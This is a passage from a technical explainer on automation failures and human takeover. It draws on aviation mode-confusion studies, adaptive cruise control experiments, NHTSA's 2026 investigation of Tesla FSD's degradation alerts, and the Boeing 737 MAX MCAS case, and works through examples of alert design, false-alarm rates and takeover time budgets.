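| Dirt blocks the radar of a car's cruise control | "Cruise control limited" | "No automatic braking for vehicles ahead. Cruise control is only holding your speed. Brake for traffic yourself, starting now." |
| A sepsis model stops receiving blood counts | "Data feed error" | "Sepsis scores have left out blood counts since 14:00. Other alerts work. Reassess your patients within the hour." |
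| A router sends a security review to a weaker model | "Review complete" | "A less capable model wrote this review. It can still find common flaws. Have a colleague check the code before release." |

Operators need to know what still works so that they don't distrust it, as the pilots of China Airlines 006 did when they decided that three working instruments had failed. They also need a deadline for responding so that they can judge whether there is time to finish their current task first.

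A complete message can be too long to read in time. The cruise control message has 19 words. At four words a second, a driver needs nearly five seconds to read it, and a car at 30 m/s covers about 140 metres in that time. If the driver must act at once, the system should signal the required action first, with a single word or a sound, and the explanation can follow.

### Status displays, alerts and margins

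A *status display*, like the mode letters on a cockpit screen, continuously shows the present state. Operators can check it at any time, but they have to look. A *one-time alert*, such as a chime, draws attention when the state changes but leaves no lasting sign of the change. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty chirped for one second, so an officer who came on watch later could not have heard it. The two work better together, with a sound to mark the change and text that stays until the protection returns.

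Neither shows a loss approaching. For that, the operator needs a *continuous display of margin*, such as the share of an autopilot's authority in use. The same idea works for braking. Suppose that a car's cruise control follows another vehicle at 89 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, or about 37 metres, and can brake at up to 2.7 m/s². If the vehicle ahead slows down by Δv and then holds its new speed, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is at least

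a = Δv²/2d

where d is the gap. If the vehicle ahead slows by 10 m/s, the cruise control needs about half of its available braking. If it slows by 15 m/s, the cruise control needs about 110%, so the driver must brake as well. The change in speed is only half as large again, but the braking required has more than doubled. An alert at 100% would come when the system had nothing left, whereas a margin display would already have shown the driver that half was gone.

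### How often pilots miss a displayed change

When the autopilot on a Boeing airliner changes mode, a green box appears around the new mode's name for about ten seconds. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a 2004 paper in which two Boeing researchers reported that 30 to 40% of these changes went undetected.

An eye-tracking experiment that Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007 provides more detail. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers built several problems into the flight and recorded where the pilots looked.

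Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the results. During an automated approach, the pilots spent about 2% of their time looking at the mode display, compared with 14% on the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude. They often failed to look at a new mode within 20 seconds:

| Kind of mode change | Share not looked at within 20 seconds |
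|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 34% |
| Automatic, and expected | 31% |
| Automatic, and less expected | 40% |

Pilots therefore missed the less expected changes most often, although these were the changes for which they most needed the display.

Mumaw was also one of the two Boeing researchers, and Boeing's range matches these percentages. That range may come from the same experiment, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

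A 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, which Mumaw and colleagues also review, does provide some. Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator between Amsterdam and London, twice each. Eye-tracking data covered 418 mode changes, and pilots did not look at 40% of them within 20 seconds. Policy required pilots to check each change on the display and then call it out. They called out only 146 of 521 changes, and in 114 of those callouts the pilot spoke before looking. These pilots were probably announcing the mode they expected, so their callouts did not verify the actual mode.

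Two pilots are likely to miss many of the same changes. In the studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, the pilot who was monitoring divided their attention in much the same way as the pilot who was flying. A second pilot therefore helps less than if the two missed changes independently. In that case, if each missed 40% of changes, they would both miss the same change only 16% of the time.

Missed changes also affect the flight path. Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

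All these percentages come from simulators. Reports from real flights show that the same thing happens there, but not how often. Rosenkrans quotes a report from December 2007 in which turbulence behind another aircraft switched a Boeing 737 out of the mode that was turning it to its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller intervened, by which time the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course.

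### Looking without understanding

Making the mode display easier to see would solve only part of the problem. Three times during each 747 flight, the researchers replaced the displayed mode with one that was wrong for that phase and left it there for several minutes. Pilots looked at a false mode on 31 of these occasions and called it out as wrong only once.

In another test, the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would not start the descent automatically. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that they had the right mode. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the active mode but done nothing. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised.

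According to Mumaw and Billman, someone may look at a display without taking it in because they are daydreaming, listening to the radio or seeing what they expect to see. In one psychology experiment, almost half the people following the action in a video didn't notice a "gorilla" walk through it. Audible warnings can also fail. In several crashes, pilots who had probably become disoriented kept pushing the nose down while a voice warned of terrain, sometimes for as long as ten seconds.

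Other pilots notice the mode's name but don't know what it implies. A NASA study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner, described in Aviation Today, found 289 rules for changing between vertical modes. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them, and some annunciations that looked alike led to very different flight paths. The article also lists failing to recognise that a mode has removed a protection as one of the most common mode errors.

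One remedy is to display what the aircraft will do rather than a mode name. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal with indications such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", and seven modes instead of the 25 or so on a typical airliner. Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, blames economics for the failure to adopt better designs, because a new interface can mean more training, a separate pilot qualification and a greater risk of certification problems. He proposes adding a screen that uses simple graphics to show what the automation is doing and what it will do next. The screen would fit existing aircraft, but it has had only initial evaluation.

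Displays can also show the value the operator should expect. Mumaw and colleagues describe a pilot who sets an altimeter to a pressure of 30.22 inches of mercury instead of 29.22. The aircraft is then 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter indicates, but nothing about "30.22" looks wrong. Skilled pilots catch such errors because they have already worked out a likely pressure from weather reports. A display that put the forecast pressure beside the entered one would make the error visible to less skilled pilots too. A hospital dashboard could likewise show that a model normally raises 170 alerts per 1,000 patients beside today's figure of 240.

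### Showing drivers the limits of cruise control

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a continuous display of margin in a driving simulator. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead. Their simulated version imitated a 2004 Mercedes-Benz system, which could use only about a third of the car's braking power.

A dashboard screen showed a yellow shape that sank as the time gap to the vehicle ahead shortened, grew taller as a collision came closer, and grew wider as the difference in speed increased. The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the car was catching up with the vehicle ahead, and a trapezoid when that vehicle was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the limits of the cruise control's braking, and the driver had to brake when the shape crossed them.

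Twenty-four drivers took part, half with the display and half without. Each made four 20-minute drives, two of them with cruise control available. In the heavy-traffic drive, the vehicle ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently. They had no collisions, while the other group had five.

The display did not seem to distract the drivers who had it. All the drivers also had to answer spoken questions about restaurants. In the rain drives, those with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for the others, and were no less accurate. In the traffic drives, the difference was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance.

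In rain, the display did not measurably improve how drivers responded to cruise control failures. Rain blocked the radar for up to about five seconds at a time, and the car then sped up as if the road were clear. The shape on the display faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier, and froze when the radar lost the vehicle ahead. Seppelt and Lee think the fading made the freezing harder to notice. Drivers also tended to switch off the cruise control in rain, which left few failures to compare.

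The rain result matters more for silent degradation. In traffic, drivers could already see the vehicle ahead braking, and the display reinforced this. But nothing on the road shows that the radar has stopped working, so the driver depends much more on the display.

There are other reasons for caution. There were only five collisions, and the statistical test treats them as independent, which would be wrong if one driver had several. Each drive with cruise control had up to 44 failures, far more than anyone would meet on the road. Seppelt and Lee argue that this kept drivers unusually alert, so the display might help more in real cars, where failures are rare. But it might help less if drivers stop looking at a screen that rarely shows anything important. Seppelt and Lee also suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but their experiment compared the display only with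 no display, not with a warning.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, tested early buyers of adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator. When a critical event exceeded the system's limits, all but one driver responded to the alerts, but only two knew that the cruise control in their own cars did not detect stopped vehicles. Drivers can therefore respond well to an alert without understanding the system, but they will get no alert about a vehicle the system has not detected.

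A display of what the system has detected could help. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers using Stop & Go Adaptive Cruise Control* compares three designs. All show the mode, but only one, modelled on a radar screen, also shows where the detected vehicle is. A driver who sees a stopped lorry on the road but not on that screen has reason to brake, but has to look at both to notice the difference.

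### Why most alerts about rare losses are false

Adding alerts to catch what people miss on a display would produce mostly false alarms, because serious losses are rare. The detector of unfamiliar hospital inputs had the same problem.

Suppose that a system checks itself regularly and is degraded in 0.1% of those checks. Its detector catches 95% of the losses and gives a false alarm in 2% of the healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, the results are:

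| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded (100 checks) | 95 | 5 |
| Healthy (99,900 checks) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are correct, or about 1 in 22. In general, if p is the share of checks in which the system is degraded, h the share of losses that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, the false-alarm rate largely determines the share of alerts that are correct. Even a detector that caught every loss would be right in only 1 of 21 alerts.

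By these figures, a car that checks itself once a minute would give about 1.2 false alarms per hour of driving and a correct alert about once every 18 hours, which few drivers would tolerate for long.

### What nuisance alerts do to operators and designers

A *nuisance alert* is an alert that needs no response, either because it is false or because it reports something harmless. Harmless alerts can be just as common as false ones. Björklund's crews had 521 mode changes in 12 flights, or about 43 per flight. If a chime sounded for each change, every chime would be accurate, but most would report routine changes, and pilots would soon learn to ignore them.

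Ignoring such alerts can be reasonable. If a driver has to stop for ten minutes to inspect the sensors after each alert, and 1 alert in 22 is correct, the driver spends 220 minutes for every real fault found. But the driver cannot tell which alerts are correct. If drivers respond to half the alerts at random, the share of losses that anyone acts on falls from 95% to about 48%.

Lost trust may also be slow to return. In Seppelt and Lee's experiment, failures grew worse until the middle of each period of rain or traffic and then eased in the same pattern. Drivers used the cruise control less in the second half than in the first, even though it was equally reliable in both. Trust in an alert might recover as slowly, although Seppelt and Lee did not test this.

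Designers feel the same pressure, because users complain about nuisance alerts and rarely about alerts that never came. They may make the alert quieter, shorten it or choose milder words, as Tesla did when it softened the "FSD Degraded" alert in its driver assistance system. This makes the alert less annoying, but it softens the 95 alerts for real losses as well as the 1,998 false ones. Still only 1 alert in 22 reports a real loss, and the operator is now more likely to miss it.

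Raising the detector's threshold instead would give the operator fewer interruptions but more silent degradation.

### Graded alerts and better detectors

A graded alert becomes more insistent as the evidence gets stronger or the deadline gets closer. Suppose that the detector's 2,093 alerts first appear only as a line on the status display, and that the system then runs a second, different check. This check confirms 90% of the real losses and 5% of the false ones, and only a confirmed loss sets off a chime:

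| | Real losses | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chime | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
| Status line only | about 9 | about 1,898 | 0.5% |

The operator hears 185 chimes instead of 2,093, and nearly half of them are correct. However, nine or ten real losses appear only as a line of text that the operator may never read. The second check also takes time, so this arrangement suits losses that allow some delay, but not a sudden brake failure in a car.

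The second check must also use different evidence from the first, which the Royal Majesty's position alarm did not. Suppose a system has two detectors like the original one and alerts the operator only when both agree. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 90% of losses with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, and about 69% of alerts are correct. If the second detector gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where the first does, instead of 2%, only about 31% of alerts are correct.

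A better detector would help most by giving fewer false alarms. If the original detector still caught 95% of losses but its false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, about 1 alert in 3 would be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 1 in 2 would be correct.

Designers can also use the table of mode changes described earlier to find those that remove a protection without a command from the operator, and sound a chime only for these. Most of the 43 changes on a short flight would then be silent.

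Aviation guidance includes a form of graded alert. According to Rosenkrans, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests a box and flashing for about ten seconds when a waiting mode becomes active. The 747 pilots missed many changes despite a green box, so the box alone is not enough. The FAA also says a sound may be appropriate when an autopilot has to hold a sustained correction or nears its limit. Some specialists call this "bark before bite" because the pilot hears a warning before the autopilot disconnects.

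An alert triggered by the consequences of a loss can catch one that the operator missed. In February 2007, a DC-9 first officer was wiping the controls with a wet cloth and accidentally knocked the autopilot out of the mode that held the aircraft's altitude. The aircraft began to climb slowly, and neither pilot noticed. An alarm that compared the aircraft's altitude with the selected one sounded when the difference reached 250 feet, and the crew descended after straying by about 300 feet. Because the alarm monitored altitude rather than the autopilot's mode, it could warn the crew only after the aircraft had left its assigned altitude.

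## Giving the operator time to take over

An operator who hears and understands an alert may still have too little time to act on it. Designers who rely on a person as the fallback therefore need a time budget, which adds up how long each step takes from the loss of capability to the end of the danger.

### The time budget

For a car, the budget has four parts:

- **Detection.** The system recognises that it can no longer cope with the conditions.
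- **Alert.** It signals this to the driver.
- **Takeover.** The driver looks up, works out what is happening and starts to brake or steer.
- **Manoeuvre.** The car slows down, stops or changes course.

During the first three, the car usually keeps moving at full speed. If they take t_D, t_A and t_O seconds, the earlier formula for stopping distance becomes

d = v(t_D + t_A + t_O) + v²/2a

where v is the speed and a is the braking. Suppose that the car is travelling at 30 m/s, and that the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car covers 75 m before the driver brakes and about 64 m afterwards. The alert must therefore come at least 139 m before the obstacle, which the car would reach 4.6 seconds later if nobody braked. If the system also takes a second to detect the problem and half a second to signal it, the total rises to 184 m.

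A slightly late alert can still lead to a severe crash, because most of the braking takes place at the end of the budget:

| Alert before the obstacle | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 s | 64 m | None |
| 4.0 s | 45 m | 59 km/h |
| 3.5 s | 30 m | 79 km/h |
| 3.0 s | 15 m | 95 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 0 m | 108 km/h |

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed 2.5 seconds. A driver who needs five seconds must have 214 m, and one who needs ten must have 364 m. It would also be wrong to design for an average, because if half of all drivers take longer than 2.5 seconds, an alert at 139 m comes too late for that half.

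In the earlier fog example, the car could detect an obstacle only 50 m ahead. At 30 m/s it covers that distance in 1.7 seconds, so a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to reach the brake would hit the obstacle first. An alert triggered by the obstacle would come too late, so the system has to alert the driver to the fog itself, before it detects any obstacle.

Even then, the driver may see no farther through the fog than the camera does. If the car relied on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over, it could stop within 50 m only from speeds up to about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The automation alone could stop within that distance from 23 m/s because it starts braking after half a second.

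### When no alert comes

In a *silent failure*, the automation stops responding without an alert. The driver has to notice the failure from the car's behaviour, which may show little sign of it at first.

Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 m when its cruise control stops reacting to the car ahead. The car ahead then brakes to a stop. The table shows how soon the driver must begin braking at 7 m/s² to avoid a collision.

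| Braking of the vehicle ahead | Gap lost in the first second | Latest time to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1 m | 5.7 s |
| 4 m/s² | 2 m | 3.1 s |
| 7 m/s² | 3.5 m | 1.5 s |

A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond to the brake lights will avoid a crash in the first two cases. But a driver who is used to the cruise control may first wait to see whether it brakes. Waiting one second raises the total to 3.5 seconds, which is too long in the second case as well. Waiting is reasonable when the system nearly always responds, so a good record can make a silent failure more dangerous.

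If the cruise control also speeds up, as in Seppelt and Lee's simulated rain, the driver gets another cue but the gap closes faster.

### Tesla's move to cameras only

Warning time is the central issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision by the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also developed a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor, and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

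Radar could help in some of these conditions. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) cites a radar range of more than 150 m in fog or rain, longer than the 139 m in the example above. Dirt or heavy rain can block radar, but fog and glare are less likely to disable both a camera and a radar than to disable two cameras.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

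NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it raised the concern that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions. This would mean the driver has to keep the car within its operational design domain, possibly without knowing where the limits are.

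On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) notes that an engineering analysis typically comes before a potential recall. But a recall is not certain. NHTSA closed its separate investigation of Tesla's remote driving feature after Tesla issued updates, some of them meant to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation on the cameras.

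### What the crash data show

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or possibly both. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system missed the degradation or alerted the driver too late. In each of these further crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

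Tesla analysed the nine crashes and estimated that its update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had been running it. An earlier alert might only have reduced the speed at impact, so the estimate does not mean that the update would have prevented those three crashes. The estimate also implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six.

The nine crashes do not show how often the system fails. If it detects glare in time and the driver takes over, there is no crash to report, so a set of crashes will contain mostly failures even if failures are rare. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help compare the number of crashes with the distance driven.

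The true number may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA has narrowed the focus of its case. In 2024 it defined the alleged defect as a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) defines it as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A car that drives badly in fog could therefore avoid the alleged defect if it recognised the problem and alerted the driver in time.

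NHTSA asked Tesla for most of the figures in the time budget:

- the time from when fog, glare or another obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it;
- the time from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
- the time from first detection until the driver receives an alert;
- the time from the alert until the system disengages.

It also asked whether the car brakes, slows down or steers before it disengages, and how far the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A separate request covers research on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene. A measured distribution of those times would be a much better basis for the budget than an assumed 2.5 seconds.

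Another request is to identify the conditions the system cannot recognise at all. In these conditions, detection time has no upper limit, and the driver gets no alert, however well Tesla designs its alerts.

NHTSA also asked for background documents. One, which Tesla had already submitted, is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive but weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

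### The change to the "FSD Degraded" alert

According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

Removing the chime probably matters more than changing the colour. A driver who glances at the screen every ten seconds will see a silent message five seconds after it appears, on average. At 30 m/s the car covers 150 m in that time, more than the 139 m the driver needs to take over and stop. The airline pilots in the 747 experiment failed to see many mode changes within 20 seconds. A car at this speed would cover 600 m in 20 seconds.

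Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms. NHTSA asked about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. The agency also requested the numbers of correct and false detections and any trade-offs Tesla observed. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether Tesla improved the detector or made it less likely to report real problems.

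### Whether the driver is ready

Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On this view, the driver should already be watching the road and needs no promise of warning time.

But some of Tesla's public statements could lead drivers to expect more. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to prepare to take over as fog thickens.

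Tesla also uses a camera inside the car to check that the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can blind the cameras facing the road, and drivers put on sunglasses in the same conditions. This may create a common-cause failure in which the road cameras and the driver monitoring fail at the same time.

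A takeover budget is meaningless if the driver is asleep. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash cannot yet count as evidence about the system.

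### What is alleged and what is established

NHTSA set 12 August 2026 as the deadline for Tesla's answers. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the details of each crash, the full list of driver alerts and the changes meant to reduce false detections. The answer about the "FSD Degraded" alert was still due in August. Digital Trends' timeline of the case, which runs to the Fairfield crash in October, lists no outcome.

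| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Tesla began moving to cameras only in 2021 and added degradation detection | Stated by NHTSA as fact |
| The 2024 update made the alert yellow and removed the chime | Stated by NHTSA as fact |
| Alerts were missing or came just before the crash | NHTSA's finding for the crashes it reviewed |
| The degradation detection system has a safety defect | Alleged and still under investigation |
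| The later update may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own estimate |
| A newer way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare | Tesla's claim, for which NHTSA has requested test results |
| Removing the chime made drivers respond later | Plausible, but not established |

### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Even an alert operator with enough time may lack the skill to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation erodes the skill operators need in an emergency, because it removes the routine work that gave them practice. They are left to handle the situations the automation cannot, which are likely to be harder than the routine work was.

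Improving the automation makes taking over harder in one respect, because the operator gets less practice at it. Someone who drives 300 hours a year takes over about three times a year if the car needs help once in 100 hours, but only about once in three years if it needs help once in 1,000 hours.

Better automation can still reduce accidents even if it leaves drivers out of practice. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 emergencies a year and drivers mishandle 5% of them, causing 50 accidents. Better automation cuts the emergencies to 100, but the drivers are now out of practice and mishandle 20% of them, causing 20 accidents. Accidents fall by 60%, while emergencies fall by 90%. The drivers would have to mishandle more than half of the remaining emergencies for accidents to increase.

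The aviation evidence shows that routine work with automation does not teach people to handle emergencies. The copilots of Air France 447 had never practised a stall at high altitude, and experience helped Sarter and Woods's pilots less in rare situations than in everyday tasks. The evidence does not show that automation eroded pilots' skills, because nobody had measured the same pilots' skills before they started using it.

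To test for erosion, researchers need to measure people's unaided performance before and after a period with automation. For example, a hospital could compare how often its endoscopists find polyps without artificial intelligence (AI) before and after they get used to working with it. If the share of examinations in which they find a polyp falls from 30% to 25%, the hospital needs about 1,250 unaided examinations from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

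A fall could still have several explanations. The later patients might have had fewer polyps, or the doctors might have been busier. The doctors might also have still known how to search but paid less attention after months of the AI's help. A comparison group that never used the AI would help rule out the first two explanations. Retesting the doctors after a few weeks without the AI would help with the third, since attention should recover faster than a lost skill.

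The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Regular practice can maintain a skill, as when pilots fly by hand or train for failures in a simulator. But the practice has to include rare situations. An hour of driving on a clear road does little to prepare someone for a sudden takeover in fog, and even less to help a driver who wasn't watching.

### Slowing down while the driver responds

The best way to rely less on a fast human response is for the automation to start making the situation safer before anyone takes over. In the time budget, the car covered 75 m at full speed while the driver responded. If the car brakes gently during that time, it needs less distance, and the benefit grows with the driver's delay. The table gives the total distance needed from an initial 30 m/s, with the driver again braking at 7 m/s² after taking over.

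| Driver's takeover time | Car keeps its speed | Car slows at 2 m/s² | Car slows at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 139 m | 113 m | 91 m |
| 5 s | 214 m | 154 m | 107 m |
| 10 s | 364 m | 207 m | 113 m |

In the last column, a driver who takes four times as long to respond needs only 22 m more. After 7.5 seconds the car has stopped by itself, so it no longer matters whether the driver responds.

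A driver behind may not expect the car to slow down, especially in fog, and false alarms would slow it for no reason. A gentle reduction in speed after weak evidence, followed by harder braking if the evidence gets stronger, would limit both problems. The car must also start early, since even full braking from 30 m/s takes 64 m.

UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane keeping, combines a takeover request with a fallback of this kind. The system issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to resume control, and keeps driving while it waits. It must escalate the demand if the driver does not react. If the driver still does not take over, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which slows the car to a stop with its hazard lights on. The system must also monitor whether the driver is available to take over, and must brake or steer on its own if a collision is imminent.

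The regulation treats a driver's failure to respond as foreseeable, so a late takeover need not cause a crash. FSD is in a different legal category because its driver must supervise continuously. But an inattentive driver needs just as much time to take over in either category, and driver-assistance systems could use the same fallback.

### Stopping, or switching to a simpler controller

Stopping is safe only in some places. A car on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but one that stops in a motorway lane in fog is an obstacle hidden from the next car. A designer should therefore rank the possible stopping places by safety and make sure the car can still reach one of them with the sensors it has left. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying.

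One such fallback is a simpler controller that engineers can check thoroughly. The main controller, which may include a neural network, works normally while a monitor watches it. If the monitor detects that the car is about to leave the region where the simple controller can keep it safe, the simple controller takes over.

The switch must happen while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose the controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², and switching takes 0.2 seconds. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 6 m during the switch and another 90 m before it stops, so the monitor must act when an obstacle is still at least 96 m away. This threshold is easy to calculate and test because the controller only brakes.

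A simple controller does not help if it depends on the same blinded camera. It needs a different sensor, or an action that is reasonably safe without one, such as slowing down in its lane while the lane markings are visible. It also has to keep the important protections. The A330's alternate law is a simpler controller, but it dropped the automatic stall protection and relied on the pilots to take over that task within seconds.

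### Handing over to a remote operator

Driverless vehicles have nobody on board to take over, so some designs use a remote operator in a control centre. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe one in which an on-board monitor, called a dependability cage, continuously checks that a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles. If the vehicle no longer meets its safety requirements, responsibility can pass to the operator in defined steps. In one example, the operator only lowers the vehicle's speed while it passes a car with its hazard lights on, then returns full control to the vehicle.

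Dividing responsibility this way makes clear who is in charge at each moment, which reduces the risk of mode confusion. Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the method on parcel delivery, in a laboratory and on a test track. The method depends on a network that can carry large amounts of sensor data with little delay.

A remote operator also needs time to understand the situation and may be busy with another vehicle. Suppose one operator supervises 100 vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help once every ten hours. The operator then gets ten requests an hour, which take half an hour to handle. If fog causes 20 vehicles to request help at once, the last one waits 57 minutes. Each vehicle must therefore be able to reach a safe state by itself before the operator responds.

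## Approving a system and its updates

Evidence about a system's safe operating envelope applies to the tested version. An update creates a new version, and whoever approves it must decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### How a better average can hide a lost protection

Suppose a hospital uses a program that proposes drug doses, and a separate check blocks any dose above the maximum. The supplier then offers version 2 of the program, which makes half as many mistakes. Unlike version 1, it sends large doses in grams, but the check reads them as milligrams. The check therefore treats an overdose of 4 g as a harmless 4 mg and doesn't block it.

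| In 100,000 orders | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses proposed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% |
| Dangerous overdoses among them | 20 | 10 |
| Share of overdoses that the check blocks | 95% | 40% |
| Overdoses that get through | 1 | 6 |

The last row is N × q × (1 − c), where N is the number of orders, q is the share that are dangerous overdoses, and c is the share of those overdoses that the check blocks. Version 2 halves q, so the check could miss 10% of overdoses instead of 5% before patients were worse off, but it misses 60%.

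An ordinary acceptance test would probably approve version 2. A random sample of 2,000 orders has an 82% chance of containing no dangerous overdose, and if it did contain one, that would be only one of about 20 errors. But a tester who deliberately entered a few overdoses in each unit would find the fault within minutes.

The supplier did not touch the dose check, so a test limited to the parts that changed would miss the fault too. Each update therefore needs tests of every protective function and of overall performance. This is expensive for a supplier that releases software every week, but the supplier can run automated tests on every version and keep tests with human operators for updates that change what operators see or have to do.

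### The Boeing 737 MAX: a new function that disabled an old protection

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of an older airliner. Its flight control software included a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

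The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, and could do so again after the pilot corrected it.

Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, point out that MCAS also disabled an existing protection. Other automatic functions can move the tail by mistake, so the 737 has a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the tail's motor when the pilot pulls the control column the other way. MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing's design bypassed the switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back would therefore stop another runaway function but not MCAS, and the pilot could not tell which was running. A table of modes and protections would have listed the floor switch as disabled while MCAS was active.

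On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty left sensor. The captain's stall warning began at liftoff, and alerts for disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings followed within seconds. Raising the flaps armed MCAS, which the crew did not know existed. The captain used a thumb switch to counter 21 MCAS activations, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

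### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The fullest official account is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its language about Boeing is severe, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews to draw on.

Together with Boeing's own statements, the inquiry gives this sequence:

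- **2012.** A Boeing test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and considers the result catastrophic.
- **2013.** Boeing employees describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, speed trim, rather than as a new one.
- **2016.** Boeing makes MCAS stronger during flight testing. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, agrees to leave it out of the pilots' manuals.
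- **March 2017.** The FAA certifies the aircraft.
- **Later in 2017.** Boeing engineers discover that an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors does not work on most of the aircraft.
- **November 2018.** After the Lion Air crash, Boeing informs airlines about MCAS and about the limits of the alert.
- **10 March 2019.** Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes after MCAS activates, killing all 157 people on board.

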